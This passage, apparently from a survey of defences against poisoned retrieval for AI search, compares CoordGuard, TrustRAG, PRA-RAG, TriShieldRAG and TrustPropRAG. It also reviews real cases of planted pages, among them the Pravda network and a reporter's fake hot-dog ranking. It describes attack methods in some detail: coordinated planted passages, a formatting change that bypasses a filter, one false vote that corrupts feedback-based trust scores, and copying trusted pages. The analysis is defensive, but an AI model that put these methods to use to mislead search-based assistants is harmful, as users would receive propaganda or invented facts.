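An attacker who knows about CoordGuard can try to make the planted passages less alike. When Li, Guo and Xu generated less coordinated passages, attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time with CoordGuard and 55.0% without it. Giving the passages conflicting arguments for the same wrong answer did not help the attacker, because they were all still about the subject of the question and so remained similar.

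Jiao and colleagues also let the attacker use GuardRAG's decisions to choose the planted passages. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for a simpler attempt to split the planted passages into two groups. Neither experiment tested an attacker who optimises the text against the whole system at once, so these figures are not upper limits on attack success.

### TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and GRADA on the same attack

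Li, Guo and Xu also tested earlier defences on their planted passages. One of them, TrustRAG, first clusters passages to filter out suspicious ones, then uses the model's own knowledge to settle conflicts. With the first stage alone, attack success was 31.3% and clean accuracy was 29.9%. Adding the second stage lowered attack success to 27.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 21.7%. The model could answer few of the questions from its own knowledge, so that knowledge was a poor basis for settling conflicts.

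With a lower threshold, CoordGuard had 26.7% attack success and 30.2% clean accuracy, both better than TrustRAG's first stage. BiRD, another recent defence, came close to CoordGuard's strictest setting, with 18.2% attack success and 22.2% clean accuracy. But when the experimenters tuned BiRD to keep clean accuracy at about 30%, attack success rose to 47.9%.

GRADA builds a graph of the similarity between passages and ranks them with PageRank, optionally mixing in their relevance to the question. In a single run, attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time without the relevance term and 35.2% of the time when it had full weight, compared with 15.3% for CoordGuard. Relevance is a bad signal here because the attacker wrote the planted passages to be relevant.

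SeCon-RAG did worst in that run, at 40.7%, but the version tested splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one, which under this attack is often the planted one. The method published in *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats an unusually tight cluster as suspicious. It removes a document only if a second check, which compares the document's content with a few verified documents, also flags it. The model then looks for remaining conflicts before it answers. The 40.7% is therefore good evidence against keeping the more consistent cluster, but not against the published method.

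### PRA-RAG's limit

That comparison did not include *PRA-RAG*, the defence that compares combinations of texts by position. Its tests used eight retrieved texts, which make 56 groups of three. The method looks for the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. If most groups contain no planted text, most of the groups in that region should be clean too.

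With one planted text, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the condition fails. For long lists, the condition holds only while less than about 21% of the texts are planted, which is far short of a majority. The limit is the same for ReliabilityRAG's samples of three because the arithmetic is the same.

In the tests, 20% of the texts were poisoned, which means one or two out of eight. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 3% for TrustRAG, 9% for RobustRAG and 46% with no defence. This is a strong result against a small number of planted texts.

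PRA-RAG's proof is less reassuring than these numbers. It limits the angle by which an attacker can shift the numerical representation of the selected texts. In the same test, this limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Representations with nothing in common are 90 degrees apart, so an answer could change completely within the limit.

### Three models that read the same passages

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence. The first layer screens each document on its own, and the second scores documents by source, relevance and agreement with the rest of the list. The third puts the question to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, which might seem to provide independent opinions.

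The full system cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1% against the original planted texts. Nearly all of that reduction came from one rule in the first layer, which could be bypassed with a small formatting change to the planted texts. After that change, the first layer blocked none of 500 planted documents, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

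One reason is that planted texts started to look more consistent than honest ones sooner than Mohanty and colleagues had predicted. They expected this to happen when planted texts made up half of the list, but it happened at 21% on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA. The second layer measures agreement by shared words, and texts written to support one claim share many. On a collection of web snippets, where honest texts also share a lot of standard wording, planted texts had to reach 56% of the list.

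Mohanty and colleagues tested the panel by having all three models read the same five passages. They varied how many of the five were planted, and asked 100 questions for each number of planted passages. An agreement of 1 means all three models gave the same answer.

| Planted passages out of five | Attacker's answer given | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
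| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five passages were false, and in that case they were wrong 99% of the time. They agreed almost as often when nothing was planted, so an operator who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the two situations apart. The three companies train their models separately, but the models made the same mistakes here because they were given the same evidence.

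Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, is a better way to get independent answers than using models from different companies. But if one attacker wrote three of the five passages, all three readings produce the same false answer, and a vote counts them as three independent answers.

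## TrustPropRAG: spreading user feedback across related documents

When planted passages agree with each other and honest passages do too, a system needs information from outside the documents to tell them apart. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) introduces TrustPropRAG, which gets this information from user feedback. The system links documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. When a user marks one document as reliable or unreliable, the system also changes the scores of the documents linked to it, so a few judgements can cover much of a collection.

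### A sum of squares

TrustPropRAG gives each document i a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. It adds a supportive link between two documents if they come from the same source or if an NLI model classifies them as supporting each other, and a contradictory link if the model classifies them as contradicting each other. Each link has a weight w. For links based on the NLI model, w is the model's confidence.

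The system then finds the scores that make this total as small as possible:

- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each supportive link
- plus w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each contradictory link
- plus (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each judged document, where yᵢ is 0.9 for "reliable" and 0.1 for "unreliable".

Two documents that support each other therefore get similar scores, while two that contradict each other get scores that add up to about 1. A setting controls how much the judgements count relative to the links, and Li and Chen left it at 1.

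The part for links is older than RAG. The 2011 survey *Node Classification in Social Networks* describes the same formula, up to a change of scale, in work by Goldberg and colleagues. Its example is a pair of videos that the same people often watch but that may take opposite sides in a debate, so a link between them can mean that their labels should differ.

### Three documents and one judgement

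Suppose that document A supports B, B contradicts C, and both links have a weight of 1. Before anyone gives feedback, the total is

(a − b)² + (b + c − 1)².

It is zero whenever the scores have the form (t, t, 1 − t). This includes trusting A and B fully and C not at all, as well as trusting C fully and A and B not at all. The links therefore show which documents belong together, but not which side is true.

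If a user marks A as reliable, the formula gains the term (a − 0.9)², and the total is zero only when A and B score 0.9 and C scores 0.1. If the user was wrong, the two false documents get 0.9 and the true one gets 0.1. The total is still zero, so the mistake can't be detected from it.

Conflicting judgements produce a compromise. If one user marks A as reliable and another marks C as reliable, A and C both get 0.7 and B gets 0.5.

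In practice the program returns an answer even without feedback, because it gives each document a starting score. It adds up the document's supportive links, subtracts its contradictory ones and rescales the results to run from 0.3 to 0.7. In the example, A starts at 0.7, B at 0.5 and C at 0.3. The program then adjusts the scores step by step until they settle at about 0.63 for A and B and 0.37 for C. So without feedback it gives higher scores to the side with more support, much as a vote would, even if A and B were planted.

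The rule for contradictions works poorly when there are more than two answers. Li and Chen intend it to ensure that at most one of two contradictory documents is trusted, but the formula also raises their combined score when both scores are low. Suppose one page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and another gives Melbourne. If a user marks the Sydney page as unreliable and there are no other pages, the Melbourne page gets 0.9. If a third page correctly gives Canberra and the user marks only that one as reliable, it gets just 0.67. The two wrong pages get 0.44 each, because they contradict each other and their scores are supposed to add up to 1. Li and Chen's tests probably contained few such cases, since they generated false documents using Zou and colleagues' method, which supports one chosen wrong answer per question.

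### How far a judgement reaches

Li and Chen prove a lemma that bounds how much changing one judgement can move another document's score. The bound shrinks with each link between the two documents, by a constant factor that depends on the graph. The effects of several judgements add up. The proof requires every connected part of the graph to contain at least one judged document.

The lemma sets an upper limit on a judgement's influence, but the actual influence need not fade with distance. In the three-document example, the limit falls by about 40% per link, yet the judgement on A moves C's score as far as it moves A's. The same would happen along a chain of a hundred documents if only A had been judged. Influence fades with distance only where other judgements pull the scores back. The system is meant for sparse feedback, where one mistaken judgement can decide the scores of a whole connected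 group.

Errors from mislabelled links can spread in the same way. If the NLI model mistakes the contradiction between B and C for support, C gets 0.9 instead of 0.1, and so does every document connected to a judgement only through supportive links from C. The error in this example doesn't shrink with distance, although Li and Chen argue that a mislabelled link matters less for documents further away.

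### From scores to answers

When a question arrives, the system ranks each document by

0.6 × trust + 0.4 × relevance,

where relevance is the retriever's similarity score, rescaled. The top five documents go to the answering model. The prompt gives each document's score and a label: "high" from 0.7 up, "low" from 0.3 down and "medium" in between. It instructs the model to prefer high-trust documents and to ignore or discount low-trust ones.

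Trust has a lot of influence in this formula. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, a false page that matches the question perfectly but has a trust score of 0.1 gets 0.46. A trusted page on an unrelated subject gets 0.54 and ranks above it. Li and Chen found that accuracy hardly changed when the weight on trust was between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8, accuracy fell slightly as irrelevant pages moved up.

The system calculates the trust scores in advance, so they add almost no time to answering a question. Finding the best scores for about 1,000 documents took less than half a second. Building the graph took much longer, between 10 and 18 minutes, because the NLI model compared every pair of documents. At about two milliseconds per pair, a collection of a million documents would take more than 30 years on the same graphics card. A large system would have to compare only documents on similar subjects.

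### Results on 900 questions

Li and Chen drew 300 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into Microsoft's Bing. For half of the questions, they added synthetic documents that contradicted the correct answer. They gave the system feedback on 30% of all documents.

The table shows results with one of the three retrievers, averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Exact match is the share of replies that contain the reference answer. The last two columns give the share of the top five documents that were factual, meaning not synthetic.

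| Question set | Exact match, no defence | ReliabilityRAG | TrustPropRAG | Factual, no defence | Factual, TrustPropRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 54% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 48% | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 49% | 92% |

Across all three retrievers, the factual share rose from between 38% and 57% to between 77% and 96%. Exact match was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than with the strongest rival method. That rival was ReliabilityRAG, alone or tied, in seven of the nine combinations of question set and retriever. A gain of 0.03 is nine questions in 300 and could be chance, but TrustPropRAG came first in all nine combinations.

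The rise in the factual share overstates the improvement because the share includes any factual document, even one about a different question. The collections hold only about three documents per question, so a list of five will usually include some about other questions. Filling those places with trusted but irrelevant documents raises the factual share without helping the model answer, so exact match is the better measure.

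Li and Chen also switched off parts of the system, using MS MARCO and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Version | Exact match | Factual documents in top five |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 54% |
| Scores in the prompt, without optimisation | 0.27 | 54% |
| Optimised scores in the prompt only | 0.35 | 54% |
| Optimised scores in the ranking only | 0.41 | 87% |
| Optimised scores in both | 0.46 | 88% |

Putting scores in the prompt helped only after the system had optimised them. The optimised scores added 0.07 on their own and 0.05 on top of the new ranking. The new ranking helped more than the scores in the prompt, which agrees with Deng and colleagues' comparison of removal and labels.

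Another comparison isolates the effect of spreading the feedback. With GPT-4o-mini on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, exact match was 0.31 without a defence. It rose to 0.36 when the system promoted documents users had marked as reliable, removed those marked as unreliable, and left the rest unchanged. The full system, which also spreads the feedback to related documents, reached 0.49.

### Help from the set-up

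Those numbers depend on feedback that was better than real users could give. Li and Chen expect feedback to come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, or from clicks and reading time. A separate method would then trace it back to the documents behind each answer. In the tests, the experimenters instead picked documents at random and gave each one its true label.

Real user feedback is harder to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in people's replies to chatbots and used it to train a model. The feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. This evidence is indirect because the study didn't score documents, but TrustPropRAG would also have to work out which of five documents to blame for a bad answer.

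The source links helped the system even more. Natural Questions and MS MARCO don't include source information, so Li and Chen made up groups of documents to stand in for sources. Each group contained either only factual documents or only contradictory ones, so a single correct judgement on any member reveals whether the whole group is factual or contradictory. With feedback on 30% of documents, a group of ten has a 97% chance of containing at least one judged document.

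Li and Chen cite Hwang and colleagues as the precedent for simulating sources. But even the good sources in that benchmark have some false documents, as real websites do. TrustPropRAG's source links would raise the scores of those documents towards the scores of the source's other documents.

Without the source links, exact match in the GPT-4o-mini test fell from 0.49 to 0.44, and the factual share fell from 92% to 79%. The NLI links alone therefore still help, though their quality is modest. On MS MARCO, 65% of the contradictory links and 71% of the supportive ones were correct, and the model linked fewer than a fifth of the pairs it should have. The scoring was generous, because it counted any two false documents as a correct supportive pair, even if they covered different subjects. Under this scoring, supportive links drawn at random would have been right at least half the time.

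Li and Chen conclude that their system beats the rival methods even with NLI links alone, but they published comparisons of that version only with the undefended system and the one that uses feedback without spreading it. ReliabilityRAG averaged about 0.44 on the same two question sets with the same retriever, although over three answering models instead of one. The lead over ReliabilityRAG may therefore come mostly from source groups that separated true documents from false ones.

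### Was ReliabilityRAG tested correctly?

In the ReliabilityRAG algorithm that Shen and colleagues published, the answering model reads the full text of a consistent set of documents. Li and Chen write that ReliabilityRAG produces the answer from these documents by "keyword aggregation", but that step belongs to RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues mention that other methods could be added after the documents are selected, but they tested ReliabilityRAG with ordinary answer generation.

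This may only be an error in the description, because Li and Chen say they used each competing method's original prompts. If the test did reduce the selected documents to keywords, it probably understated ReliabilityRAG's accuracy, since RobustRAG scored lower in Shen and colleagues' tests. Li and Chen have released their code, so other researchers can check how the test was run.

The comparison favoured TrustPropRAG in two other ways. First, TrustPropRAG received the true label of almost one document in three, while ReliabilityRAG received no feedback. A fairer baseline would have removed every document marked as unreliable before looking for contradictions. Second, about half of the five retrieved documents were false on average when no defence was used, so many lists must have fallen outside ReliabilityRAG's guarantee, which requires most of the documents to be genuine.

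Li and Chen also tested TrustPropRAG without synthetic documents, on 100 questions for which real Google results disagreed. It again had feedback on 30% of the documents. Exact match was 0.59 with TrustPropRAG, 0.56 with ReliabilityRAG and 0.48 with no defence. TrustPropRAG's lead over ReliabilityRAG is only three questions, which is too few to show that it is more accurate.

### Random mistakes and organised votes

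To test the system with bad feedback, Li and Chen randomly reversed up to 40% of the labels. Exact match on MS MARCO was still higher than without feedback. Most of the benefit came from the first 10% of documents judged, so an operator might need far fewer judgements than the main tests used.

Random mistakes in user feedback do the least harm because they mostly cancel out. If 60% of the judgements on a closely linked group of true documents are correct, the group's scores will settle near 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A group of false documents with the same error rate will settle near 0.42, so the true documents still rank higher, though by a smaller margin.

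Li and Chen did not test false votes from an organised group, which would concentrate them. Suppose an attacker plants ten pages that support one another and marks one as reliable. If nobody else has judged these pages or the ones that contradict them, all ten get a score near 0.9 and the honest pages get one near 0.1. This attack takes a single vote, whereas 40% random errors on MS MARCO amount to nearly a hundred wrong labels. Honest judgements of either set of pages would limit the damage, but there may be none for a new or obscure subject.

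Attacks through user feedback have worked in other systems. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's up and down votes can plant false facts in a language model that is later trained on those votes.

Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, is a closer comparison because it also turns many people's ratings into a score. Its algorithm publishes a note when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran that algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters did not coordinate. The algorithm filters out raters who often differ from the final decision, but above that share the bad raters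 had shifted the decisions themselves. A group making up 5% to 20% of the raters could also suppress specific notes it targeted.

The two algorithms differ, so the 12% figure does not apply to TrustPropRAG. But TrustPropRAG has no equivalent of the filter, because its formula includes each judgement but not who made it.

### TrustRank: 178 sites chosen by hand

Search engines faced a version of this problem more than twenty years ago. Spammers built thousands of pages that linked to one another to raise their PageRank, and people could check only a tiny part of the web by hand. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed starting from a few sites that an expert had checked and spreading trust along their links. Li and Chen's method follows much the same plan, although they compare it to label propagation, a machine-learning technique, and do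 not mention TrustRank.

TrustRank relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Each site passes on 85% of its trust, split equally among the sites it links to. Trust therefore decreases at every step by design, whereas TrustPropRAG's scores can spread any distance without decreasing.

Gyöngyi and colleagues applied this to 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They first looked for sites from which many others could be reached. Gyöngyi examined 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and have an identifiable organisation in charge, such as a government body, a university or a company.

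To test the result, they sorted the sites into twenty groups from highest score to lowest and checked a sample from each. The top five groups under TrustRank contained almost no spam. Under ordinary PageRank, nearly 20% of the sample from the second group was spam, and the share reached 50% in a lower group.

Spammers could still gain trust by posting links on unmoderated message boards. Some also built "honey pots", useful pages that good sites would link to, with hidden links to spam. But linking to a good site earned a spammer no trust, because trust flowed only in the direction of the link. In TrustPropRAG, support works in both directions. An attacker can copy most of a trusted page and add one false sentence. If the NLI model classifies the two pages as supporting each other, the copy gains trust without any action by the trusted site.

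An operator could choose starting points as strictly as TrustRank does, by accepting judgements only from vetted reviewers. TrustRank's 178 starting sites were about one in every 174,000 sites, so the list of starting points can be short when the links are good. Relying on vetted reviewers would stop outsiders from voting for their own pages, but not from copying trusted ones.

Vetted judgements also don't reach every source. In the TrustRank study, more than 13 million sites had no links from any other site, so they all got a trust score of zero, whether they were good or bad. Similarly, when a group of documents in TrustPropRAG has no link to a judged document, their scores depend on the starting rule, which favours the side with more supporting pages.

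## Planted pages in live AI search

In most of the tests so far, experimenters added their own falsehoods to prepared collections or saved search results. On the live web, other people write the false pages, and a defence has to work with whatever the search engine returns. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have documented several cases in enough detail to work out how the defences would have handled them.

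### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the articles are meant for AI systems instead of human readers.

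NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to elicit misinformation. About a third of the answers repeated the claim. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate for four chatbots that were asked 13 yes/no questions repeatedly from Manchester and Bern.

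| | NewsGuard's audit | Academic study |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two studies' results differ much more on repetition than on links. Two of the chatbots NewsGuard tested never cite sources. Excluding them raises NewsGuard's figure for links to about 16%, twice the academic figure, while the figures for repetition differ by a factor of more than six.

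Part of that gap exists because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

The wording of the questions also matters. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, often citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited the network, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). But loaded wording can't explain everything, because four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested also answered a neutral question by repeating a claim about soldiers burning an effigy of Trump.

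A third possible reason is timing. Five of the 13 academic questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for almost seven weeks. By then, chatbots could find pages refuting those claims, and the companies had had time to react.

### Questions with little coverage

Alyukov and colleagues also recorded which questions led to Pravda links. Three questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to the network. Five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. These produced 20 links in 160 answers. NewsGuard's five questions produced the other 14.

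Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable pages are scarce, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. They argue that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. However, a network that copies everything will also fill many gaps without aiming at them. There is some evidence of intent elsewhere. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, describes a sanctioned Russian company's leaked plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plans don't show that the method worked.

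A contradiction check is likely to work better on well-covered questions than on obscure ones. When someone asks whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, many news pages contradict the Pravda sites, so ReliabilityRAG would probably discard the Pravda pages. For a question about the Armenian laboratories, it might find only several copies of one story, which agree with each other.

A source score could do better here, because a site's record on well-covered subjects gives some indication of how far to trust it on obscure ones. RA-RAG would give the Pravda sites low scores if its test questions covered major news events and the pool included enough independent news outlets. But if it treated 150 sites with the same owner as 150 separate sources, they could outvote the other sources and get the highest scores. The network also keeps adding new domains, which have no record to score.

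### When the reliable pages say nothing

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions with little or no mainstream coverage. It was published by the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims from pro-Kremlin sites. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

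Those figures include answers with a clear warning. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Even these stricter figures are far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. The models differ, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, since GDI looked for subjects that reliable outlets had not covered.

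One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported the capture. According to GDI, mainstream outlets had not covered it because it had not happened. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from stating the capture as fact to finding no evidence for it. In the latter case, it noted that the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements.

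That is a sensible inference, but RA-RAG and ReliabilityRAG would have discarded the evidence for it. Given only an assessment that doesn't mention Volnoye, the model would answer "I don't know", and both systems ignore such answers. Only the Russian claim and its copies would remain. A model that reads all the pages together can at least detect that an expected report is missing, although Mistral did so inconsistently.

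Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that every report it had found came from the Russian Defence Ministry. Tracing reports to a common source is a simpler form of copy detection than the one Dong and colleagues designed, because it needs no record of shared mistakes, but it works only when the pages name their original source.

### Blocking the sites did not remove the claims

GDI also tested excluding sites altogether, the strictest possible source score. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to leave out and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The search results included at least one of those sites in 30 cases without the list and in one case with it.

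The answers changed much less. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no sign that removing almost all the listed sites made the answers more accurate. A likely reason is that other sites carry the same claims. NewsGuard had warned of this problem in 2025. The Pravda sites republish other people's falsehoods, so blocking them leaves the originals online.

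NewsGuard reports a much better result in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*. Its staff gave commercial language models two sets of the company's data and asked about false claims from Russian influence operations. The models repeated none of them, while the ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims in one answer out of five. But NewsGuard sells its data, which include a catalogue of known false claims and site ratings. If the catalogue was one of the two sets, the models could have looked up the claims, and the result would be weak evidence of how well site ratings work on a new falsehood.

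### One page about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could plant a false answer. He published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude did not repeat it.

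Suppose that a search returned Germain's page and nine pages about other eating contests, none of which answered the question. The defences would then have worked as follows:

- RobustRAG would have had only one useful answer, so every keyword from Germain's page would have passed its threshold.
- ReliabilityRAG would have dropped the nine unhelpful pages and kept Germain's as the largest consistent group. In the sampling version, his page would have had all the remaining weight, even if it had started in tenth place.
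- RA-RAG would have had no score for his site unless its documents had answered some of the test questions. If the operator had given new sites any positive weight, his answer would have won unopposed.
- Source-Aware Reranking would have halved the page's score because it was a blog. The page might still have been among the five that the model read, and it would have been the only one with an answer.

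MIRAGE might have rejected the page, because when too few websites supply the evidence, it falls back on the model's memory, which is unlikely to include a contest that never took place. But the same rule also discards many true answers about small places, small companies and recent events that only one site has covered.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take Germain's title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the AI answers continued to name him. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article made clear that it was false. If he is right, the first falsehood prevailed over the second because of the number of pages that mentioned it. A contradiction check could make the same mistake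 if the answering model took Germain's name from articles about the hoax and missed that they were refuting it.

According to Germain, the companies said they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked about hot dogs, Google's overview no longer named him, and ChatGPT attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. But Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and when the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's overview repeated his invented details about a "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland". So the correction may have depended on publicity about the hot dog page.

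Refutations help once they exist. In a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, some chatbots corrected their answers days later, often citing the charity's articles, but others continued to give incorrect information. Under ReliabilityRAG, a single refutation would only tie with a single false page, and the one ranked higher in search would win.

Germain also found companies using the same method to sell things. AI answers repeated one brand's claim that its cannabis gummies had no side effects, and drew on press releases to recommend hair transplant clinics in Turkey. A contradiction check would miss these cases because recommendations rarely contradict one another.

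### A propaganda outlet posing as a charity

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test of five models by the British think tank Demos. The researchers turned 50 claims from the foundation's articles, such as one that Ukraine uses dead soldiers in meat products, into prompts in English, French and German. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller, who co-wrote the study, gives the total as 3,000 responses.

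Of the responses, 16.6% endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

A score based on the type of source could make this worse. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's factors would give an outlet that passed as a charity twice the score of a page of unknown origin with the same similarity score. The foundation was on public sanctions lists, but a system checking them would also need to know that the website belonged to the foundation.

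The Demos results don't show how often ordinary users see such answers. OpenAI replied that the researchers tested a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product.

### When the whole first page is wrong

In the same month, NPR and NewsGuard tested finished products on 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares six chatbots, the AI summaries of three search engines and the ordinary results of four search engines, using one neutral and one leading question about each narrative. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries did so less often, though still in most cases overall, and Bing's summaries failed more often than they succeeded.

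NPR also counted worse failures, in which a chatbot's answer or a summary did not challenge the falsehood at all, or every relevant result on a search engine's first page repeated it uncritically. Chatbots failed this way less often than search engines, and summaries failed this way more often than search engines.

The search failures are a problem for any defence that relies on rank. ReliabilityRAG assumes that attackers will struggle to reach high positions, which is plausible when many good pages compete for them. On an obscure question, a false page may rank first because no good page covers the topic. If all the relevant results are false, all the weight given to relevant results goes to false pages, however steeply the weights fall with rank.

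The AI tools linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did. The AI tools' advantage may therefore come more from how they use their sources than from finding better ones. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

Google disagreed with NPR's method and called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair objection to treating the results as an error rate for all searches. But planted pages have the least competition on rare questions, so tests of common questions would miss much of the problem.

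### What the companies promise

Google's spam policies for web search prohibit attempts to manipulate its generative AI responses. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added this on 15 May 2026, three months after Germain's test, as a clarification of existing rules. The policy gives Google grounds to act against a page like Germain's once Google finds it, but does not cover an honest mistake on the only page about a subject.

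In its reply to NPR, OpenAI cited its published guidelines for its models, which call for "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic replied that Claude is designed to note when sources conflict or carry a particular viewpoint. Microsoft said that its answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. These statements set out aims but don't explain how a product rates a source or how many independent sources it needs before it answers. Microsoft's products no longer generate a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company.

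Checking the sources is not always possible. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to work out from the text which ones it had used.
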